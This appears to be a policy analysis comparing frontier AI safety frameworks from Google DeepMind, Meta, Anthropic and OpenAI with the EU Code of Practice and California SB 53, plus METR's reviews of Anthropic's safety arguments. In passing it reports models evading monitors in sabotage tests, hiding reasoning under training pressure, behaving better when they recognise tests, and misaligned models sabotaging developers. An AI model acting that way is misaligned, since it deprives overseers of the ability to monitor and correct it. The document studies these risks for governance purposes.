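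That does not show that Astra would count as Level 2, because it was following testers' instructions when it evaded monitors in sabotage tasks. But Google's safeguard for Level 1 works only while models write down their plans, so it weakens if they write down less of them.

Models may also reach both levels at once. Google's scheme assumes a period in which a model is stealthy enough to be dangerous but still reveals its plans in writing. But models may become that stealthy only after they learn to do difficult thinking without writing it down. The first model to reach Level 1 would then also be at Level 2, and the safeguard specified for Level 1 would never have been useful.

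### Alert thresholds and response plans

Google runs "early warning evaluations" to detect when a model may be nearing a critical level. Each has an *alert threshold*, set low enough to flag a model that might reach the level before the next round of tests. After an alert, staff study how close the model is to that level and draw up a response plan, which usually means applying safeguards.

In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, using tests meant to trigger an alert before a model came within sixfold of a critical level. A model that narrowly missed triggering the alert could grow almost to the critical level before its next test, leaving almost no time to prepare. Anthropic had the same buffer but tested after every fourfold increase, which left more room for error. Later versions of Google's framework give no figures, but say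 the company may test more often or move the threshold if progress makes its buffer inadequate.

The company also weakened its statements about what it would do if caught unprepared. In 2024 it said it "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or take other steps such as designing more precise tests. In February 2025 it said a response plan "may involve" a hold, and the two later versions do not mention a hold. Version 3.1 still requires adequate security for continuing to develop a model at a critical level, but it requires safeguards against misuse only for releasing the model outside the company.

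Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro all reached Google DeepMind's alert threshold for cyberattacks. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, where the 2.5 models had solved 6. Google DeepMind had expected these challenges to become too easy and had developed 13 harder ones that simulate whole attacks. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, so the company decided that the model was below the critical level and kept its existing safeguards in place as a precaution. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

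When Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google could not at first rule out that the model had passed the critical level. Later analysis satisfied the company that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro then did better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about the same on another, but did not reach the alert threshold. Between the two models, Google had revised its framework to measure expected real-world harm instead of ability alone.

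That change is reasonable in principle, since answering questions about a virus is much easier than making one. Experts who tried to get dangerous help from Gemini 3 Pro found that it mostly saved them time. Google also kept its safeguards on. Still, a more capable model did not trigger an alert that its predecessor had, because Google had changed how it assessed the risk.

The most recent evidence on the two highest levels, which concern AI research, comes from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some components are becoming automated with humans still involved. That suggests Google is not yet obliged to provide SL3 security, let alone SL4. The report also describes a trusted-access programme called Fairwind. Later in October, Google released another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to cyber defenders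 first (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*).

Outsiders have few ways to check these judgments. In February 2025, the company named three internal councils that might approve a response plan. The current version of its framework refers only to "the appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, judged the update an improvement overall but called its governance section thin and noted that the company still relies on internal judgment.

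### Other companies

Meta's first Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, called a model Critical if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack and no safeguard could reduce the risk enough in the planned setting. Meta would then stop development and restrict the model to a small number of experts. Like Google's Level 2, this top tier began where safeguards failed, but Meta said what it would do at that point. The weakness was that Meta decided whether its own safeguards had failed, and it promised security only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable.

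*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria draw on nuclear power, aviation and finance, and follow a method that Simeon Campos, the critic of Anthropic's first policy, developed with colleagues. The scores are useful for comparing whole policies, but a company could do fairly well on most criteria and still have nothing written for its most dangerous level.

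METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also counts 12 developers with published policies. In late 2025, at least a quarter of them, including three of the leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), had not written the safeguards for at least one of their upper levels. The count does not show whether the other nine prepared better, since a company that never names a higher level cannot be counted as leaving its safeguards undefined.

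## Public rules on tiers that no model has reached

A company that leaves a tier undefined in its own policy may still have to describe it to a government. Companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* followed in July 2025, and California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) that September. Of these, only the European code calls for developers to describe safeguards for a level their models have not reached, and an outline is enough.

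| | Seoul commitments | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary promise | Voluntary way of meeting legal duties | Law |
| A threshold no model has reached | Implied | At least one for each major risk | Optional |
| Safeguards for that threshold | How the company will find them | High-level description | How the company approaches safeguards in general |
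| Forecast of when a model will reach it | No | Yes, with reasons | No |
| If the safeguards fall short | In the extreme, no development or release | No going ahead until the risk is acceptable | Whatever the company's own framework promises |

### Seoul: a method and a promise to stop

Sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks before a summit in France in early 2025. According to the UK government, each framework was to outline when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced them.

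The companies promised to explain how they would identify and implement safeguards to keep risks within their thresholds. A company can keep that promise without naming any safeguard for a future model. It can describe a review process instead, as Google DeepMind does for most of its safeguards other than security.

The promise about stopping is stronger. Companies agreed to continue only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below their thresholds, and in extreme cases not to develop or deploy a model at all. A company whose model had reached a threshold with no safeguards in place could hardly claim that the risk was below it, so the commitments contain a kind of default halt. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges its own remaining risk, and nobody can penalise it for getting either wrong.

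Ten months after the summit in France, METR still counted only 12 published policies. Nine contained capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting development.

### Three duties in the EU Code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers can meet these duties by following the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission, or they can choose another way, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. A year later, the Commission gained powers to enforce them, including the power to demand information and recall models.

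A developer that signs the Code has to write a safety framework and send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules. Two of the Code's measures deal with levels that the developer's models have not reached.

Measure 4.1 requires the developer to sort each major risk into tiers. The tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do, and there must be at least one that the model has not reached. The developer must always use such tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people. For other risks, the developer may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

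Measure 1.1 adds the other two duties. The framework must contain a "high-level description" of the safeguards the developer would need at each tier. It must also include an estimate of when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on forecasts made jointly with other companies. The developer must give the reasons, assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate.

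Together these duties resemble the promise Anthropic made in 2023, and later abandoned, to define each level before reaching the one below. If a new model reaches the developer's top tier, the developer in effect has to add another tier before releasing the model. The Code goes further than the narrow reading of Anthropic's promise because it covers safeguards as well as abilities and tests. But like that promise, it does not guarantee any particular amount of notice, because it sets no minimum distance between tiers.

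OpenAI's instruction for its Critical tier, to halt until someone has specified the safeguards, would probably not satisfy Measure 1.1 on its own. The measure requires a company to describe the safeguards it would need, and the instruction covers only what OpenAI will do without them. OpenAI could point to its general standard of sufficiently minimising severe harm, but that standard does not specify the safeguards either.

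Measure 4.2 of the Code also limits when a developer may proceed. It may go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable, it must deal with that first. If a developer forecasts that it will reach the next tier in six months and has nothing ready for it, the AI Office can use that forecast as evidence of a foreseeable problem.

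The developer decides what counts as acceptable but must justify its criteria. It must also leave a safety margin in case tests are weak, the model later becomes more capable, or attackers get around the safeguards. Anthropic has since argued that regulation should centre on judging developers' arguments for safety, which the Code already requires them to supply.

Other parts of the Code also require developers to plan ahead. When a developer releases a model, it must tell the AI Office how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, how more advanced models may differ, and what new safeguards it intends to add. It must review its framework at least once a year with the following 12 months in mind. Its security goal must account for the abilities it expects its models to have. However, the Code's preamble describes information about future developments as "subject to change",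 so a developer does not break a commitment if a forecast turns out wrong.

### Filling in one unreached tier

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives sample rules for an imaginary developer. A model reaches the lower tier for cyberattacks if it can solve half of the hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. In November 2025 METR added a higher tier, for which the challenges take 40 hours.

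Before developing a model in the higher tier, a developer following METR's safeguards would reach SL4 on RAND's security scale and warn government cyber agencies about the abilities it expects. Inside the company, only carefully vetted teams could use the model's full hacking abilities, and only in isolated test environments. Customers who wanted those abilities would need background checks, and usage limits would prevent them from running a sustained campaign.

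METR left the forecast blank, with spaces for the dates by which the developer sees a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of reaching the tier. To fill it in, suppose that the developer's best model can solve 10-hour challenges and that this length doubles every d months. The time until it can solve 40-hour challenges is then

months = d × log₂(40 / 10) = 2d

If the developer thinks a doubling will most likely take six months, but could take as little as four or as long as nine, its central estimate for two doublings is 12 months and its range is 8 to 18. These numbers are invented, but the method is simple enough that an outsider could check it against the next model's results.

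A developer that wanted to keep its options open could write something much looser:

| Duty | A specific entry | A vague entry |
|---|---|---|
| Define the tier | Solves half of a fixed set of hacking challenges that take a typical expert 40 hours | Carries out complex attacks with little human help, as measured by internal tests |
| Outline the safeguards | SL4 security before development; vetted users only; constant monitoring; limits on usage | Enhanced security and access controls in proportion to the risk |
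| Forecast its arrival | 10 percent chance within 8 months, 50 percent within 12, 90 percent within 18, from the doubling times above | Between six months and four years, because progress is hard to predict |

The vague entry includes something that could count toward each duty. The AI Office would still have grounds to object, because the Code requires measurable tiers, properly justified forecasts, and a framework that is "state-of-the-art" overall. The Code must also be interpreted in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce serious risks. But it requires only a high-level description of safeguards, and a lawyer could argue that one sentence is enough.

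The specific entry is much better, but it does not show that the developer will be safe. METR warns that the safeguards it lists may not be enough for their tiers, and that the Code does not prescribe them. METR also noted in its August draft (METR, 2025) that nobody had yet developed the security measures for SL4 and above. The imaginary developer expects the model in about a year, so it would be promising security that does not yet exist. RAND and Anthropic both expected security against states to take much longer than a year to build.

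The date and outline are still useful because the AI Office can use them to ask the developer, a year in advance, who is building the security and what will happen if they don't finish. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave outsiders no such date for ASL-4 security. But the Code doesn't require the developer to start work by a particular date, and a developer could file a forecast every year without hiring anyone.

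Three developers had already treated models as possibly able to help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and METR pointed out that a company in this position needs a second, higher tier. In its example, METR suggested a tier for models that raise experts to the level of a leading state weapons programme, but did not write the safeguards. METR was only illustrating a format, so the omission proves little about how hard such safeguards are to write. However, the suggested tier is very close to the weapons threshold whose safeguards Anthropic left for a future update.

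### Who sees the European answers

Developers have to give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of approving it. But under Measure 10.2, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* reproduces, they have to publish a summary only if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They can remove material to protect their safeguards or sensitive commercial information.

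OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework as its public summary. If such a summary gives no safeguards for an upper tier, readers can't tell whether the company has left the tier blank or has described it only to the regulator, the AI Office. It is then almost entirely up to the office to check whether the company later follows its plan.

The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter doubted that the office was ready for this. In a statement published with the Code, they praised its staff but said that it was "nobody's job" to scan the frontier of AI development. They asked for a technical foresight unit and for the AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. Without a foresight unit, officials would find it hard to tell whether a forecast was careful or just convenient.

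As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published any assessment of how a developer filled in an unreached tier, or any enforcement decision on the point. Nobody outside the process knows whether the Commission would accept an entry as vague as the one above. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that officials met the Code's signatories on 17 July and discussed how information about models in use could support risk assessments. Developers are supposed to use the same kind of information to improve their forecasts.

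### California: penalties for broken promises

SB 53 is narrower than the bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An analysis for the California Legislature called SB 53 "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

These companies must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, according to AGORA's archive copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). These include thresholds for catastrophic abilities, safeguards, outside assessment, security for unreleased models, risks from internal use, and the events that would lead the company to update the framework.

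The law leaves the number of thresholds to the company, whose framework "may include" several tiers. It ties safeguards to the results of the company's assessments and does not mention levels that models have yet to reach. A developer that defines one threshold, explains what it does there, and writes nothing about more dangerous levels therefore does not break the law by that omission alone.

Leaving a tier's safeguards undefined could lead to a violation in other ways. A company that implied it had safeguards it had not written might be making a materially false or misleading statement, unless it acted in good faith and the statement was reasonable. A company would be failing to comply with its own framework if it promised there to define a tier by a deadline and missed it, or promised to halt training by default and kept training.

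Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for even the smallest company covered. The larger problem is that a company can be penalized for breaking a commitment it has published but not for failing to make one. Its lawyers therefore have some reason to recommend leaving an upper tier blank, because a detailed tier creates duties that the company might later breach.

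Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the framework the law requires. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI describes its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond what the law requires. If the halt at Critical appears only in the Preparedness Framework, California may be unable to enforce it as part of the company's legal framework. The attorney general could respond that the voluntary policy also counts, because the law broadly defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. Members of Congress have proposed federal rules that would go further, but none is yet law.

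SB 53 does more to expose changes. A company that makes a "material modification" to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It needs no approval and can act on the change before explaining it, whereas Anthropic's 2023 policy required publication first. The law does not define a material modification, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out. Google DeepMind removed its level for models that could evade monitoring and left the removal out of its list of changes, and a company might argue that an edit like this is not material. The EU Code avoids this argument by requiring developers to record how and why they made every update, but that record goes to the AI Office and need not be public.

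The 30 days also matter when a company fills in the safeguards for a blank tier. Adding them would almost certainly be a material modification, so the company would have to justify its choices. But it could add the safeguards, release the model the same week and publish its reasons a month later. Until then, Californians would learn only what the company put in the report it must publish with the model, which has to summarise its risk assessments and the other steps it took to follow its framework.

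## Anthropic's 2026 rewrite: arguments for safety instead of lists of controls

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, Anthropic dropped its plan to define ASL-4 and ASL-5, at a time when European regulators were already asking developers to outline safeguards for models they had not built. Anthropic kept ASL-3 as a name for protections it already had. For more dangerous models, it now asks developers for a strong argument that they have contained the risk, and lets them choose the safeguards. Anthropic commits to waiting for such an argument only in certain competitive situations.

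### Why Anthropic stopped planning ASL-4

Anthropic published its reasons the same day. It had left the later levels "largely undefined" because it was hard to choose safeguards for models several generations away, and it had hoped to add detail as it learned more. It had also thought that some of the later safeguards, such as reliably preventing states from misusing a model, would probably be more than one company could manage. Those safeguards would depend on other people, and Anthropic had hoped that by the time they were needed, everyone would see the dangers and governments would help.

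Part of the plan worked. Anthropic had to build better classifiers to meet ASL-3, the cost turned out to be reasonable, and rivals adopted similar policies.

The thresholds were blurrier than Anthropic had expected. It had wanted to be able to announce that a model had passed one and use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. Instead, it was in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get a clearer answer, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic applied its safeguards anyway, but because it was unsure of the risk, it had a weak case for asking the whole industry to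 do the same.

Governments also moved slowly. Anthropic wrote that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had yet to gain much support at the federal level in the United States.

Finally, the company concluded that the safeguards it had in mind for the higher levels might be impossible without collective action. Its example was RAND's top security level, SL5, which RAND called "currently not possible" and thought would probably need help from the national security community. The states that SL5 has to stop can recruit a company's employees as spies, tamper with hardware before the company buys it, and keep trying for years. A private company can't vet its staff with an intelligence agency's files, and it may not learn that a foreign service is targeting it unless its own government tells it.

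RAND judged SL5 to be out of reach, but Anthropic now recommends less than SL5. At the two thresholds where it mentions a RAND level, it recommends security roughly in line with SL4. That may also be out of reach for now, since METR noted in 2025 that nobody had yet developed the security measures for SL4 and above. But reaching SL4 is a smaller problem than reaching SL5, which Anthropic chose as its illustration.

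Anthropic justified this approach with an argument about competition. It wrote that if one developer pauses to build protections while others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. The argument is reasonable for dangers that any leading model would bring, such as help with weapons. As with OpenAI's clause about rivals, it is weaker for a model that might sabotage its own developer.

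### The easy definitions Anthropic turned down

Anthropic says it could have defined the ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards in a way that made compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

People who favour waiting can cite this as evidence that a company may leave a tier undefined in good faith, since Anthropic did not label whatever protections it had as ASL-4. If it had written strict requirements in 2023, it might have had to drop those as well, because it now doubted that any company could meet them alone.

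Critics can cite the same admission, since it confirms that Anthropic could have written itself an easy tier and had thought about doing so. Little stood in the way except the company's own view of the policy's spirit. The admission also weakens the argument that too little was known to define the safeguards in advance, because a company that thinks safeguards may be impossible must have some idea of what they have to achieve. By 2026, Anthropic's main difficulty was that it did not expect to be able to comply.

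Anthropic instead removed the March 2025 rule that it must describe a threshold's safeguards before training a model that reaches it. RSP 3.0 no longer contains that rule. Dropping a strict tier binds the company no more than writing an easy one would, and may bind it less, but the public learns more. An easy ASL-4 would have suggested that the danger was under control, whereas Anthropic now publishes a standard and admits that it may not meet it. Anthropic also made the change before it thought its models had reached the higher levels, which is better than making it when a finished model is waiting for release.

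### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

The centre of RSP 3.0 is a table with three columns: a capability threshold, what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and what every developer should do if the industry is to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic says that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations in the third column "unilaterally".

The thresholds cover help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and automated research. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for known weapons and for sabotage, though it gives no guarantee. It makes no such prediction for novel weapons, where the two columns are far apart:

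| | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by customers | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, extended to more uses of the model | A strong argument that even well-resourced, well-staffed groups are unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably |
| Theft of the weights | At least ASL-3 security | Security roughly in line with SL4, depending on which attackers no credible regime restrains |
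| Work with governments | Identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and give policymakers proposals for early detection and response | Nothing specific to this threshold |

Anthropic now plans to apply ASL-3 more widely where it once expected to need ASL-4. But ASL-3 no longer covers theft by the employees best placed to steal a model, and a group with millions of dollars could try to bribe one of those employees.

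The second column therefore contains roughly what an easy ASL-4 would have contained. Anthropic acknowledges this by listing what is missing in the third column. The work with policymakers is useful in its own right, since a government that detects an outbreak early can limit the damage even if a company's safeguards fail.

Anthropic later rewrote the threshold but left both columns of safeguards unchanged. In February, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing to make a weapon far more destructive than Covid-19. Version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May, changed both the ability required of the model and the harm required of the weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the model must be able to "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence is the main barrier to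 such weapons. A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes would have to be able to use it for the whole job, from designing the agent to releasing it. Without the model, the team would have needed one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon now only has to be capable of harm comparable to Covid-19 or worse.

Anthropic said the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about. The new wording requires less harm but more ability, because a model can help a team significantly without replacing its missing specialist. It is also easier to test. It is especially useful that Anthropic compares the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023, because the threshold will then not drift upwards as people get used to better tools.

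### Why Anthropic rejected lists

Anthropic explains in Appendix B that the recommendations contain few definite safeguards because it has found lists of controls for future levels "overly rigid". It prefers to say what sort of argument a developer should make and which attackers the argument should cover.

Anthropic never wrote a list of controls for ASL-4, so this experience must come mainly from ASL-3. In 2024 it replaced some detailed ASL-3 requirements with broader standards, but it also reported that ASL-3 was feasible and had led to better safeguards. Its experience with the only upper tier it wrote out is therefore weak evidence against defining tiers this way.

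The appendix is more convincing as a case for standards over checklists, which justifies changing what the commitment contains. But Anthropic's reason for not binding itself to the new standard is competition.

The strength of argument required depends on the danger. For sabotage, Anthropic says a fairly simple argument will be enough at first, based mostly on what models cannot yet do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, developers will probably need to add monitoring, limits on the models' access, and evidence that the models have no tendency to deceive. For automated research, the argument must also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive. It must allow for the possibility that AI systems have manipulated the evidence, since they may by then be doing much of the research on their own safety.

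Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument. It thinks the best solution is for third parties, probably through regulation, to decide which developers must make these arguments and which arguments are adequate. Until then, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision about its own models.

### When Anthropic would still wait

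Appendix A contains what remains of the promise to halt. Its commitments to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by the automated research threshold. (It revised that threshold in versions 3.1 and 3.4.)

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
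| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument for safety | To delay until it matches or exceeds their overall reduction of risk |
| A close competitor cannot make a strong argument, or the evidence is unclear | No commitment to delay |

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any major improvement in a rival's safeguards that it could adopt at similar or lower cost, but it does not promise to delay while it does so.

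Anthropic expects the third situation, since it rewrote the policy in case careless rivals pressed ahead. This situation is also the easiest to end up in, because companies rarely have clear evidence about each other's unreleased models. Anthropic may now proceed by default, rather than halt by default as in 2025, and has to stop only if there is evidence about rivals.

These promises apply only past the automated research threshold, so a model that could replace a weapons specialist would not trigger them. In April, Anthropic added in version 3.1 that it might pause in other circumstances too, and "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. This clarifies its attitude but does not oblige it to pause.

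### Reports, goals and reviewers

Anthropic now promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Each report describes how the models could cause catastrophe, the evidence about their abilities and behaviour, and the protections in place. Anthropic must say whether it thinks it has crossed a threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the recommended standard. It must also say whether the benefits justify the remaining risk, so it can report a substantial risk and still go ahead.

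The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. If Anthropic finds that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk, and relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to it, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. This gives the trust a veto over one kind of decision. It had no veto under the 2023 policy.

Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of "ambitious, yet achievable" goals, such as launching unconventional research projects on security and getting better at finding jailbreaks than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic promises to grade its progress in public and to try not to lower goals just because it has missed them. A team can cite a goal when it asks for staff and money, much as it could cite a written tier, but missing the goal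 does not stop a release.

Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they cannot block a model. The company asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. In April 2026, Anthropic strengthened the system by letting the trust order a review at any time and requiring the trust to approve the reviewer. In July it narrowed another check by committing to share the fully unredacted report with at least 200 employees, instead of all regular-clearance staff.

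The 2026 rewrite defines some of what Anthropic had left undefined. Anthropic now says which attackers the safeguards must defeat and, for some of them, roughly what level of security that would take. This partly provides the explanation Paul Christiano asked for in 2023.

But the strict standard is a recommendation, and the plans Anthropic has adopted fall short of it for novel weapons. Readers of the earlier policies could expect a future version to state the missing requirements. Anthropic now says only that it hopes its recommendations will become more specific over time. The gap in Anthropic's own obligations is permanent unless a government or another outside body adopts the third column.

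### The reception

Press coverage focused on the lost promise. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarized a TIME report, described the old policy as a pledge never to train a model without guaranteeing beforehand that the company's safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The word "guarantee" overstates the old promise, which had an exception for careless rivals and which the board could always change. But the reports were right about the main point, because Anthropic did give up its commitment to halt by default.

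Karnofsky, who had since joined Anthropic, defended the rewrite. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky now thinks the strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. This is only partly consistent with his position in 2024, when he treated such commitments as prototypes but still urged developers to make them.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research organisation, describes another argument for the change. Crossing one of the higher thresholds would have required very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had crossed one, which might have misled the public about the risk. This is a serious problem with any default halt that the developer triggers. Anthropic did apply ASL-3 before it had proof that this was necessary, but ASL-3 was affordable.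 Removing the penalty makes honest reporting easier. Letting an outside body decide when a model has crossed the threshold would also deal with the problem, while keeping the halt.

Mowshowitz said Anthropic had abandoned its promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous, along with many other promises, and treated the episode as a question of trust. Anthropic answers that it always meant the policy to be a "living document". That is true of the text, but some critics recalled employees telling them to hold the company to the policy as an explicit commitment. If outsiders gave Anthropic credit for binding itself, they can fairly complain that it kept that credit after dropping the constraint. They also have less reason to rely on the new promises, which the board can change in the same way.

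People were still arguing about the rewrite in October, when Nathan Calvin, who scrutinises AI companies from a safety perspective, included it in a list of nine reasons to doubt Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei replied publicly. He defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed safety measures that had cost the company money, including strict biology filters and its support for California's SB 53. Those costs are real and are evidence about Anthropic's priorities, but they don't answer Calvin's point that Anthropic no longer commits to stopping alone if it can't show that a model is safe enough.

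Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a discussion of the August edition, that he was wrong to doubt the Risk Reports, because they disclose so much that is new. Among other things, Anthropic had exposed its models' written reasoning to the grading used in training, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. It had also run some unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. Readers would not have learned about either from a list of controls for ASL-4.

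### METR's test of the argument

A policy based on arguments works only if someone can tell a good argument from a bad one. METR reviewed several of Anthropic's safety arguments in 2026 and repeatedly accepted the conclusion but found fault with the reasoning.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage Anthropic's work. It found weak reasoning in several places and worried that the model might behave better when it recognised a test. In May, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how people used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the original report alone. It agreed because of evidence that arrived after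 the model's release, including its own tests. The review was useful because Anthropic was expected to correct the public version, but the model had already been in use for months.

The most demanding test concerned misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case on eight main claims. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment across all their behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if the models were misaligned in more limited ways. Anthropic concluded that the risk was low, up from very low in February.

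On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

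A simple calculation shows why it matters which part of the argument carries the weight. Let m be the chance that a model is severely misaligned without anyone knowing, c the chance that such a model could do catastrophic harm covertly, and f the chance that the safeguards would then fail to stop it. The risk is

m × c × f

With invented values of 5 percent for m, 2 percent for c and 50 percent for f, the risk is 1 in 2,000. If a more capable model raises c to 50 percent and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 1 in 80. An argument that relies on a low c therefore gets weaker as models improve. The company then needs good evidence about m and f, and METR found that evidence lacking.

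Anthropic can fairly say that it kept to its own standard, since RSP 3.0 allows the case against sabotage to rely heavily on models' limited abilities at first. But the policy does not specify when that stops being enough, or what Anthropic must do if a reviewer accepts its conclusion but rejects its argument.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

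METR got much more access for its next project, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing, but readers could not check most of the evidence behind those conclusions.

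## Cyber capability that arrived without a written tier

The safety arguments Anthropic now asks for cover four dangers, which do not include cyberattacks. Yet in April 2026 the company withheld its strongest model from general release, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company's RSP had no threshold for that ability and no corresponding safeguards.

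### Cyber in the policy

Anthropic mentioned cyberattacks in its 2023 sketch of ASL-4. In October 2024, version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy put cyber operations on a separate list of abilities that needed investigation. The entry was still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), and the change log lists no revisions to it in between.

The entry described a model that could significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by discovering new chains of unknown flaws. Anthropic wrote that the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. Such a model might not need ASL-3 protections, because defenders could use the same abilities. The company promised to consult experts, test models before or after release, and consider tiered or phased access. It aimed to settle the threshold and safeguards in a later version of its policy.

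The current version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 3.4, sets no cyber threshold and no longer lists abilities to investigate. Risk Reports must cover at least the policy's four threats, which do not include cyber, so analysis of cyber risk is optional. OpenAI, by contrast, had written High and Critical thresholds for cyber.

Anthropic did write cyber tiers elsewhere. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that it was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53. The resulting Frontier Compliance Framework, as Anthropic describes it, covers cyber offence and sorts models into tiers:

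- **Tier 1.** The model gives meaningful technical help with attacks that use known techniques, but still needs people to complete large operations.
- **Tier 2.** The model carries out whole operations alone, develops new offensive methods and adapts to keep its access.

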